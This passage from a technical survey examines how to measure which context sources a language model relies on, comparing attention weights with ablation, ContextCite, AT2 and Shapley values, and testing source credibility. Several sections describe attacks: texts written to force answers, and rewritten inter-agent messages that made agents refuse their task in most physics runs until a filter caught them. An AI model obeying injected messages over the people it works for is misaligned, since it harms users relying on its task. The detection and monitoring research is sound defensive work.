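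Inserting commas at clause boundaries, by contrast, did improve predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter because of the information their vectors collect rather than the attention they receive. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that large changes in attention can leave predictions nearly unchanged, but the support is limited. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens but measured its effects at 40 to 90, and they ran each Llama model with only two random seeds. Commas and prepositions also carry much less content than a retrieved document.

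Two recent studies recorded attention without altering it and reached similar results. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 36 matched cases using a single layer, and the type of inserted message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. Average attention to the forbidden word within the instruction was 0.011 when models used it anyway and 0.012 when they obeyed.

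Of the early findings, Serrano and Smith's, that attention is informative but noisy, has the best support in language models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes simple averages over heads as unreliable, but its method, which learns how much each head should count, predicts the effects of removing text well. It is less certain whether a current language model could be trained to hide its attention as easily as BERT was, because Pruthi and colleagues tested nothing larger.

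If the analyst blocks only the answer's attention to the health agency's page, the page can still influence the answer through later parts of the prompt that have absorbed its content. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) blocks attention between parts of an image for a similar reason, to test how they influence one another. To cut off the agency's page completely, the analyst has to stop every later token from attending to it in every layer. This is close to deleting the page, except that the other sources keep their positions in the prompt.

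## Experiments that remove a source

The most direct test of how much a model relies on a source is to delete the source and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. Jain and Wallace applied this method, called leave-one-out ablation, to single words in small classifiers. An analyst can apply it to whole sources in a language model and compare the drop for each source with its share of attention.

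### Measuring the drop

The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually tiny, and researchers measure the drop in its logarithm instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, define the drop for a source s and an answer y as

drop(s) = (1/|y|) [log p(y | all sources) − log p(y | all sources except s)]

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Keeping the answer fixed means that both probabilities concern the same words. It also saves time, because a model can score an existing answer in a single pass but needs many steps to write a new one. With k sources, the analyst needs k + 1 passes.

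For the medical question, suppose the answer "check with a doctor" has a probability of 0.90 when all three sources are present. The table treats the answer as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Source removed | Probability of the same answer | Drop in log-probability | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (agency) | 0.85 | 0.057 | 50% |
| B (forum) | 0.93 | −0.033 | 30% |
| C (advertisement) | 0.90 | 0 | 20% |

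Attention shares and ablation both rank A first. But the forum thread, which has 30 per cent of the attention, made the answer less likely, and the advertisement had no effect. Even the agency's page had little effect, probably because the model had learned the same advice in training.

Converting the drops into shares would hide this. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a procedure that sets negative drops to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and compares each source with an even share. Here A would get 100 per cent and count as real support from the context, although removing it changed the probability by only 0.05. If any drop is positive, at least one source reaches an even share, however small the drops are. Researchers therefore need to report ablation results in their original units as well.

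### Ways of removing a source

Deleting a page also moves every later source forward, so the drop may include an effect of position. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how publishers appear in AI-generated answers, recommends stating whether later sources move or keep their places. It also warns against using citations as the outcome. A deleted page can no longer be cited, even if the content of the answer stays the same.

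Masking avoids the shift by blocking all attention to the source, as in the knockout experiments. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) uses this method. Another option is to replace the source with neutral text of the same length.

A poor replacement can change the answer's probability more than the missing content does. Yan and colleagues hid one randomly chosen passage at a time in a set of 15 text and image extracts. When they replaced the passage with blank tokens, the answer's log-probability fell by an average of 0.03 per token. When they replaced each of the passage's token vectors with the same average vector, it fell by 1.70 whichever passage they hid, because the model had never encountered such input. The amount of material removed can also change the result. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*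 (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, reports opposite conclusions about whether a model used the heart's ventricle, depending on whether the ventricle was hidden in two frames or in the whole clip.

Liu and colleagues tested whether ablation detects use or just a shared topic. They built sets of documents in which two documents contained different correct answers and the rest contained none. When the other documents came from unrelated searches, simple measures of similarity to the question identified the two useful documents almost perfectly in sets of 24, while ablation had an AUROC of 0.829. They then replaced the unrelated documents with ones on the same topic that did not contain an answer. In sets of three, two similarity measures fell to 0.444 and 0.484, about the same as guessing. Ablation scored 0.876 in sets of three and 0.824 in sets of 24.

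Liu and colleagues also report that each document's contribution shrinks as the number of documents grows. Their main estimate implies that when the number doubles, the proportion of documents counted as used falls by about 38 per cent, although some of their other calculations gave much smaller declines. They call this a dilution of attention, but they measured it by deleting documents, not by reading attention weights.

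### ContextCite

Leave-one-out ablation tests each source only when all the others are present. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random combinations instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, which they reused in their later work:

1. Choose a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Recalculate the probability p of the original answer with only that subset.
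3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from the sources present.

The linear model has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ_s w(s) v(s)

where v(s) is 1 if source s is present and 0 if it is absent. The left-hand side, called the logit of p, can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability confined between 0 and 1. The coefficient w(s) is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and it allows fewer ablations than there are sources.

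Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge such scores in two ways. One is the top-k drop, which is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together. A method that finds the important sources should produce a large drop.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the scores on random subsets of the sources. The analyst adds up the scores of the sources in each subset and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. If A scores 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.1, the predicted order of three subsets is A with B (0.8), A alone (0.5), and B with C (0.4). If the actual probabilities are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.70, the last two are in the wrong order and the LDS is 0.5. Because LDS tests sums of scores, it checks their relative sizes more strictly than a ranking of single sources does, but it can't confirm that a source deserves exactly 50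 per cent.

### AT2: learning which heads to count

ContextCite has to run its ablations again for every answer. Attribution with Attention (AT2), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs them in advance and uses them to learn which attention heads predict the effect of removing text. For each head h, it first calculates the attention mass m_h(s) on source s, averaged over the answer's tokens. The source's score is then

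score(s) = Σ_h θ_h m_h(s)

with one learned coefficient θ_h for each head, or 1,024 coefficients for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving every head the same coefficient would produce the ordinary average.

The coefficients can reverse a ranking. In an earlier example, one head gave A 0.08 and B 0.02, while another gave A 0.02 and B 0.04, so A had the higher average, 0.05 against 0.03. With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, A scores 0.026 and B scores 0.038. Coefficients can also be negative, so a head can count against a source if its attention tends to accompany a lower probability.

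To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked a random half of the context 32 times in each of 2,000 examples. They adjusted the coefficients to maximise the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining text and the logit of the answer's probability. They used single tokens as sources in training, but the coefficients also worked for whole sentences.

They tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They also tested it on a reasoning model, where the sources included the reasoning the model had written before its answer. Across these tasks, AT2 had a higher top-five drop and LDS than averaged attention, and it also did better than gradients. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Training AT2 on a general dataset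 worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given an American football report and asked how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards and listed all three distances. AT2 gave high scores to the words related to that statement, whereas averaged attention gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

AT2 does most of its computation in advance, during training, which takes about 64,000 forward passes, each a single run of the model over a text. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of the backward pass that gradients require. Methods based on ablation need at least 32 forward passes per answer for similar quality, so AT2 requires less total computation after roughly 2,000 answers.

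AT2 is good evidence that attention weights contain information about how much a model relies on each source. It is weaker evidence for attention shares, because the information appears only after ablations have been used to find which heads to count. Any fault in the ablations also affects AT2, which is trained to predict their results and tested against them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support, and AT2 measures only influence. A source may have led the model to make a statement without containing evidence that the statement is true.

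### Attention methods that need fewer ablations

AttnTrace, from Wang and colleagues, tries to correct averaged attention without training. It keeps only the most attended tokens in each text, for reasons given in the discussion of aggregation, and reruns the model on random subsets of the context. The reruns help when several texts support the same answer. Adding a copy of text A lowers A's weight, as in the three-token softmax example. A's weight recovers in random subsets that leave out the copy, so averaging over subsets partly restores its score.

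Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on contexts containing texts written to produce a particular answer, so they knew which texts it should find. On HotpotQA, 95 per cent of the texts it selected were correct, and it found 95 per cent of those it should have found. Both figures were 80 per cent for TracLLM, which relies on repeated ablation. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. But texts written to force an answer probably have unusually strong effects, so ordinary documents may be harder to tell apart.

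*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) uses 90 labelled examples from documents that mix text and images to select attention heads. It replaces the relevant passage or image with one of the same size from another document, and favours the heads whose attention to that position falls most. This helps to separate attention to content from attention to position. The paper calls the procedure causal mediation analysis, but it measures the change in attention, not in the answer.

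On 608 test questions, its F1 was 0.596 for text, 0.776 for images and 0.582 for the two combined. Asking the same model to name its evidence gave 0.485, 0.617 and 0.493, and took 15.7 seconds instead of 2.2. The test measured agreement with labelled evidence and did not check whether the answers relied on that evidence.

### When averaged attention agrees with ablation

OmniTrace, from Yan and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison. Its basic version averages the weights over all heads in the last third of the layers, then sums them over each source. This is close to the plain attention mass described earlier. The sources were seconds of video or audio, or the passages and images in a set of 15 extracts from a document.

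Yan and colleagues hid each method's top-ranked sources and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability per token. Their measure, "lift", is that drop minus the drop caused by hiding the same number of random sources. The table gives the lift from hiding 20 per cent of a recording or two of the 15 extracts. Embedding similarity ranks sources by how closely their content resembles the answer. The fitted version learns a weight for each attention head from ablations, as AT2 does.

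| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni: video / audio / documents | MiniCPM-o 4.5: video / audio / documents |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.008 / 0.034 / 0.216 | 0.030 / 0.067 / 0.248 |
| Averaged attention | 0.016 / 0.077 / 0.351 | 0.024 / 0.136 / 0.105 |
| Fitted attention | 0.014 / 0.081 / 0.374 | 0.067 / 0.169 / 0.432 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.016 / 0.100 / 0.368 | 0.037 / 0.189 / 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 0.016 / 0.099 / 0.389 | 0.050 / 0.193 / 0.453 |

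On Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged attention achieved 77 to 96 per cent of the lift of leave-one-out ablation without any extra passes, and about twice the lift of embedding similarity on video and audio. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, it achieved only 23 per cent of the leave-one-out lift for documents, less than half the lift of embedding similarity. Fitting the head weights raised this to 96 per cent. Four fifths of the fitted weight was outside the late layers, so the average had missed useful attention there.

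Yan and colleagues had chosen the late layers using Qwen2.5-Omni, which may explain part of the difference. Together with the AT2 results, this suggests that averaged attention works for some models and tasks but not others. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the averages alone, and would need to run ablations on a sample of answers from the same model and task before relying on averaged attention.

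Length is one cause of error. On documents with Qwen2.5-Omni, the rank correlation between a source's score and its length was 0.51 for averaged attention and 0.09 for leave-one-out ablation, so longer extracts received more attention without a correspondingly larger effect. Dividing by length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60 and lowering the lift. The fitted version had a correlation of 0.08, so choosing the right heads worked better than dividing by length.

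The total attention on the sources also correlated with how much a sentence depended on them. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rank correlation across individual sentences was 0.60 for audio and documents, but only 0.26 for video. This supports reporting covered mass alongside the shares.

Averaged attention was better than leave-one-out ablation at identifying the document extracts that people had marked as containing the evidence, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.721. But hiding the marked extracts lowered the answer's probability less than hiding the extracts that ablation ranked highest. A model can rely on material that a person wouldn't consider evidence, so a good score on human labels doesn't establish faithfulness.

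Attention is sometimes a better guide to the model than ablation. When Yan and colleagues hid half of each video, on both models the sources chosen by averaged attention had a larger effect than those chosen by leave-one-out ablation. Neighbouring seconds of video look much alike, so hiding one has little effect, and leave-one-out scores probably become too small to rank reliably.

### Redundant sources

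Facts can also recur within a single document. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such repetition in reports, financial filings and other long documents. For about a fifth of the questions they examined, a needed fact also appeared outside the place marked as evidence. For questions about financial reports, the figure was 54 per cent.

They then gave four models six pages that included both the marked passage and a copy of the fact. For the questions each model answered correctly, they covered either the marked passage alone or every instance of the fact they had found.

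| Model | Still correct with the marked passage covered | Still correct with every known instance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Each row covers only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect is large. For 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers, covering one passage suggested that the answer didn't depend on it, but covering every instance of the fact showed that the answer did depend on that fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers. Some answers didn't change even in the full test because the figure was still visible elsewhere, for instance in a logo.

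ContextCite instead divided the credit among the copies. With Qwen3-4B, the marked passage received about a third of the score it would have had without a copy, but all the instances together received about as much as a single passage normally would.

Covering every instance requires finding them all first. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic search that found about half of the pages with copies. Covering the instances it found still lowered survival to between 32 and 38 per cent in the three models they tested fully, close to the result of covering all the known instances. But no version of the test can show which copy the model used, because if A and B contain the same fact, the answer survives when either is removed and fails when both are, whichever one the model used.

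### Shapley values

A two-source example shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose the sources are the health agency's page and a second agency's page with the same advice. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with both pages, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.20 with neither. Together the pages raise the probability by 0.70, but removing one lowers it by only 0.02. Leave-one-out ablation therefore attributes a total of 0.04 to the two pages and leaves 0.66 unexplained.

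The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, accounts for all of it. Imagine adding the sources one at a time and recording how much each raises the probability. If A comes first, it adds 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68. If it comes second, it adds 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The average over both orders is 0.35, and the same is true of B. For n sources, with N the full set and p(S) the probability of the answer when only the sources in S are present, the general formula is

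φ(s) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{s}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] [p(S ∪ {s}) − p(S)]

The factor in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before s. The values always sum to the total gain, and two sources with identical effects receive equal values. But an exact calculation needs a probability for every subset, or 32,768 probabilities for 15 sources, so analysts usually estimate the values from a random sample.

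ContextCite fits a linear model to random subsets of the sources, which gives a related result. If we fit the model directly to the four probabilities in the example, with no penalty, A's coefficient is the average probability with A minus the average without it: 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35. With more than two sources, the coefficients can differ from Shapley values, because ContextCite is equally likely to select any subset, whereas the Shapley formula weights subsets by size.

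Shapley values also have a limitation. In the earlier question about Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire, A supplies the year and B the population. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.90 with both sources and 0.20 with one or neither. The table compares the credit A and B receive in this case with the credit they receive when they are copies of each other.

| Measure | Copies: A / B | Both needed: A / B |
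|---|---|---|
| Remove one source from the full set | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Give the model one source alone | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0 / 0 |
| Add A, then B | 0.68 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.70 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, even though only one of the two copies is needed, while both parts of the Chicago answer are. Removing one source shows the difference. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which studies software agents, likewise treats removing a component and adding it in sequence as complementary measures. An analyst who has the compute to run the passes should report at least the drop from removing each source alone and from removing all of them.

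Attention describes something different from ablation and Shapley values. In the example with copies, the model might place 95 per cent of its attention on A and 5 per cent on B. Those weights could accurately record which page it read from, but neither ablation nor Shapley values could confirm or refute that, because both depend only on the answer's probability with different sets of sources. Ablation estimates what would happen if a publisher withdrew a page. Shapley values divide the credit for the answer among the pages, using many combinations of sources that the model never received when it wrote the answer.

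This division also depends on how the analyst counts sources. If two other websites copy the second agency's page word for word, and any one of the four pages is enough to raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, each page gets a Shapley value of 0.175. The second agency's text then accounts for 0.525 of the 0.70 gain and the first agency's page for 0.175, although the copies added no evidence. Grouping the three identical pages as one source before the calculation would restore the equal split of 0.35 each. *Measuring GEO Visibility* similarly distinguishes removing one web address from removing every document that derives from the same original.

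## Whether models give credible sources more weight

Deleting the health agency's page can show that the medical assistant relied on the page, but not that it did so because the agency is credible. The assistant could have relied on the page because of its relevance, position, clear writing or agreement with another page.

An answer can even depend on a source that the assistant rejects. Suppose the assistant writes, "Some patients online report no trouble, but check with a doctor first." Deleting the forum thread would make that sentence much less likely, so the measured reliance on the thread is high, although the assistant advises against following it. A large attention weight is just as ambiguous. In Luger and colleagues' sentences about cities, one head attended most to the city that didn't belong.

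### Changing only the named source

We can test whether the assistant responds to the publisher by putting a pill seller's name on the agency's text and leaving the text unchanged. If we measure attention as well as the answer, we can also see whether the attention shares change with the answer. The results in the table are invented.

| Named publisher | Probability of the answer with the page | Probability without it | Reliance | Attention share |
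|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Pill seller | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 56% |

The assistant relies less on the same text when it carries the pill seller's name, but the page's share of attention rises. This could happen if some heads attend more to doubtful text. A reader who treated attention shares as trust would wrongly conclude that the assistant trusts the pill seller more.

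The test needs several controls. Names differ in length, so the attention mass should be summed only over the text that stays the same. The sources must also appear in the same order under each name. A health agency is usually both more credible and better known than a pill seller, so comparing two names can't separate credibility from fame. That takes many names, with credibility ratings that don't come from the model.

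### What makes a document convincing

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) changed the text instead of the source's name. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web paragraphs that support each answer. They tested five models, and the version of the dataset for LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They gave each model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which side its answer took.

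A paragraph's win rate is the proportion of these contests in which the model's answer agrees with it. Each paragraph faced at least five opponents, in both orders, giving at least ten contests.

Relevance to the question had the clearest effect. In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs that resembled the question more closely won more often. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the paragraphs that supported "yes". Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had little effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Opening with a statement that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

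These models evidently relied on text for reasons that have little to do with credibility. But the models weren't necessarily wrong to ignore the references, since a language model had added them and they didn't make any claim more likely to be true. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment can't show how the models would have responded to a publisher's name.

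Wan and colleagues asked models to rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so asking a model directly isn't a reliable substitute for the contests.

### Authorship labels

In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the named source. They gave three models a question and ten retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled each passage as written by a human or by a language model, and asked for an answer with citations. Abolghasemi (2026) gives the full results in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*.

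The table covers 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Humans wrote all the passages, and only the labels changed. Precision is the percentage of citations that pointed to the relevant passage, and recall is the percentage of questions for which the model cited that passage.

| Model | Relevant passage labelled "LLM", others "Human": precision / recall / correct answers | Relevant passage labelled "Human", others "LLM": precision / recall / correct answers |
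|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 / 71.8 / 77.2 | 52.3 / 77.2 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 / 69.6 / 78.4 | 57.4 / 77.6 / 80.8 |
| GPT-4 | 65.8 / 70.6 / 79.4 | 69.1 / 74.0 / 78.4 |

All three models cited the relevant passage more reliably when it was labelled as written by a human. The same happened when a language model had rewritten every passage, and on a second set of questions. In all these comparisons, the human label raised precision by 3.3 to 14.6 percentage points. Labels with invented personal names instead of "Human" also raised precision, though usually by less.

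The labels affected citations much more than answers. The proportion of correct answers changed by at most 2.4 points, and for GPT-4 it changed in the opposite direction. Answers may have changed little because the other nine passages contained no good alternative. A model can also take its answer from one passage and cite another, so a change in citations doesn't prove a change in reliance.

Whether human authorship is a sign of credibility is also debatable. In this experiment it carried no information about which passage was right. The instructions told the models that some documents came from humans and others from a language model, which probably made the labels more prominent than an ordinary byline. The results show that a name can change how a model treats identical text, but not that the change favours sources more likely to be right.

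### Preferences among named outlets

A better test of credibility uses names with different reputations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. In one task, a model read two news stories that had the same meaning but named different outlets, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. Khan and colleagues controlled for order and calculated how often the model chose each outlet across all pairings. If the name made no difference, every outlet would win about half the time.

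Several models, especially larger ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, strongly preferred some outlets over others. Where preferences were strong, the models ranked the outlets similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain this similarity. Later training also matters, because a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had markedly different preferences from Meta's own version.

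Some of the models' preferences followed expertise. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19 per cent if they were about computer vision. Fame alone wouldn't explain that difference, since the journal is equally famous in both cases. Models also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

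Credibility explains other results less well. *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. Some models favoured news sources with more social media followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or the year it was founded.

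The form of the name mattered too. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time when the prompt used its full name, and 53 per cent when it used its X handle. The organisation was equally credible in both cases, but the model apparently didn't connect the handle with it. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this dependence on familiar names.

Models' stated preferences often differed from their observed ones. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, favoured accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured accounts with more followers when choosing between stories. Instructions to disregard the source mostly did not work.

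In Khan and colleagues' task, models chose the better of two items, and choosing by the outlet's reputation is reasonable when the texts are equivalent. The medical assistant instead has to decide what to tell the patient. It might pick the health agency's page as more reliable than the forum thread and still base its advice on the thread. Models preferred *New England Journal of Medicine* papers on the journal's own subject, which is good evidence that they have learned something about credibility, but a choice between two items can't show how much that knowledge affects an ordinary answer.

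A model can also use evidence without allowing for its weakness. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that a model's answers became more accurate when it received unreliable evidence, which suggests that it used the evidence, but its confidence did not properly reflect the unreliability. A reader who saw only the answers would not know that the model had failed to discount the evidence.

### Attention to the source's name

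Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, varied the source named in a sentence and measured models' output and attention. Turkish speakers tend to use the past-tense ending *-DI* for something they witnessed or are willing to assert firmly, and *-mIş* for something they inferred or heard from others. Karakaş and Şimşek wrote unfinished sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both sentences report secondhand information, but the municipality is a more trustworthy source.

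The 75 native speakers used *-DI* rather than the other ending 67.7 per cent of the time after trustworthy sources and 51.8 per cent after untrustworthy ones.

Ten language models were much less consistent. The clearest effect was in Google's Gemma 3 27B when the instructions asked for a past-tense word. It used *-DI* in 97.9 per cent of usable answers after trustworthy sources and 84.5 per cent after untrustworthy ones. Most of the others showed no reliable effect, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction when the instructions didn't specify a tense. When the models had to choose between the two endings, none showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

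Karakaş and Şimşek then used the past-tense task to measure attention in two models, from the last token of the prompt to the phrase that names the source. They subtracted the attention mass on untrustworthy names from the mass on trustworthy ones.

| Model | Average difference in attention | 95% confidence interval | Pairs with more attention on the trustworthy name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted to Turkish | −0.018 | −0.051 to 0.017 | 46% |
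| Gemma 3 27B | −0.098 | −0.115 to −0.082 | 9% |

There is no strong evidence that the smaller model's attention to a name reflects trust. The larger model's attention differs reliably between trustworthy and untrustworthy names, but the untrustworthy name received more attention in most pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if attention reflected trust. Karakaş and Şimşek interpret this as a sign that the larger model is sensitive to trustworthiness, but warn that the names differed in length.

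The length of a source's name could matter a great deal. One trustworthy source, *Resmi Gazete* (the Official Gazette), is two words, while one untrustworthy source, an Instagram group that shares false news, takes five words in Turkish. A longer name can receive more attention mass even if trustworthiness has no effect on the model's attention. Comparing names of equal length would show whether the difference remains.

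Gemma 3 27B was also the only one of the two models whose endings varied reliably with the source in this task. We would expect this if its attention reflected something it used, but two models are too few to establish a connection. Each prompt had only one source, so the experiment didn't measure how attention is divided among competing sources.

### Detecting untrustworthy messages

He and colleagues checked whether attention patterns reveal that a message is faulty. For their Attention Trust Score, or A-Trust, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages between software agents. Some messages are sound, and the others each have one of six faults: factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, poor language or lack of clarity. The false claims and biased statements came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the messages with the other four faults.

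For each message, He and colleagues took the attention from the last token to the message's tokens in every head and layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They combined the token weights with a geometric mean and then averaged over the layers, which left 32 numbers, one for each head position. A separate logistic regression for each fault turned these numbers into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ_h β_h a_h

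a_h is the attention at head position h, and the constant b and the coefficients β_h are fitted during training. By default, each regression was trained on 1,500 messages with the fault and 1,500 without it. The table gives the error rates on the dataset, at thresholds chosen to balance false positives and false negatives.

| Fault | Messages with the fault that A-Trust flagged | Messages without it that A-Trust flagged |
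|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 99% | 2% |
| Lack of clarity | 98% | 9% |
| Poor language | 95% | 6% |
| Faulty logic | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | 93% | 10% |
| Factual error | 91% | 33% |

Factual error is the fault most closely related to credibility, and A-Trust detects it least well. If 100 of 1,000 messages contained factual errors, A-Trust would flag 91 of those and 297 of the other 900, so only 23 per cent of the messages it flagged would contain errors.

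The data may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. In the examples that He and colleagues print, the false message is a single short claim that Kim Jong-il is alive, while the sound one is several sentences about giraffes and natural selection. Each token in a long message tends to receive less attention because the attention is spread over more tokens. Unless the two groups contain messages of similar length, the classifier could be detecting length or format as well as error. Such differences could also explain part of the extra attention that untrustworthy messages received.

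He and colleagues tested A-Trust beyond its training data. They attacked groups of agents in four ways, for example by rewriting messages in transit or inserting errors, while the agents worked on physics, mathematics, programming and general questions. The system flagged 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages, and 7 to 10 per cent of messages when there was no attack. A method that asks a language model to rate each message flagged 50 to 68 per cent of the malicious messages. A-Trust also worked on messages from GPT-4o agents, with Llama 3.1 8B still supplying the attention weights.

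These figures reflect both the attention patterns and a second model's checks. When the factual score fell in an uncertain range, the system sent the message to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model with access to web search. This was a sensible precaution given the 33 per cent false-alarm rate, but it makes it impossible to tell how many detections came from the attention patterns.

He and colleagues also found that A-Trust separated sound messages from faulty ones more clearly than ratings did, and they describe this as a mismatch between a model's attention and its output. But the attention came from Llama 3.1 8B and the ratings in that comparison came from GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show a mismatch within one model.

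### Why a classifier can succeed where a share fails

A-Trust can be useful even if a larger attention share doesn't mean more trust, because its classifier gives different heads different coefficients, some of them negative. For factual errors, more attention at head position 28 makes the classifier more likely to report an error (the coefficient is about 40), while more attention at position 10 makes it less likely (about −33).

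Suppose these were the only two head positions and b were zero. The attention figures are invented.

| Message | Attention at position 28 | Attention at position 10 | Average | z | Probability of factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 70% |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.59 | 36% |

The two messages have the same average attention, so shares calculated from the average would be 50 per cent each. The classifier can still tell them apart because its input lists each head's attention separately. AT2 also treats heads separately, learning a coefficient for each from ablations, but it predicts a source's influence, whereas A-Trust predicts whether a message is faulty.

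A model may not use a signal that can be detected in its attention. In He and colleagues' main tests, Llama 3.1 8B both ran the agents and supplied the attention weights for A-Trust. One attack rewrote messages to make the group refuse its task. On physics questions, with all four agents connected to each other, it succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time without the A-Trust filter and 23.5 per cent with it. Without the filter, then, the agents usually followed messages that the same model's attention patterns helped to identify as malicious. If trust means giving a source weight because it is credible, the agents did not withhold trust from those messages.

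A-Trust also judges the content of messages rather than the credibility of their senders. He and colleagues come closer to credibility with a monitoring system that records each agent's past messages and removes an agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. In their tests, this identified every malicious agent and no innocent ones. But the record does not affect how the agents' own attention weights respond to a sender's name.

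Researchers could test that response by combining He and colleagues' method with the name-changing test. They would give a model identical messages under names of equal length but different credibility, and train a classifier on the model's attention to the message text. They would then check whether the classifier works on new names, and whether blocking the attention heads it uses changes how much the model relies on the message. Success on new names would show that attention carries information about the source's credibility, and a change in reliance would suggest that those heads help determine how much weight the model gives the source.

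## Whether attention learned from people's choices shows what they value

Even a model that gave credible sources more weight might not weigh them as its users would wish. The patient asking about ibuprofen may mainly want to hear from others with the same condition. Inferring users' values from a general language model's attention weights is hard to defend, because the model learns most of its attention by predicting text. The inference is easier to defend for models trained on people's choices. If a recommender accurately predicts a person's purchases, its attention may reflect something about what that person wants.

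A purchase is only one kind of evidence about what someone values, though. A traveller might buy a thriller because it was by the till, tell a friend she bought it because she likes the author, and say after some thought that she most values books that teach her something. The first is a choice, the second a stated reason and the third a considered value, which is what "user value" means here. A recommender trained on her purchases has data only on the choice.

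### Attention over a person's history

In many recommenders, the sources are the items in a person's history, and the model weighs them afresh for each new item it might recommend. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, describe a system that the Chinese retailer Alibaba used to predict whether a person would click on an advertisement. Earlier models condensed the whole history into one vector that stayed the same for every advertisement. The Deep Interest Network (DIN) calculates a new vector for each advertisement A:

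v(A) = Σⱼ a(eⱼ, v_A) eⱼ

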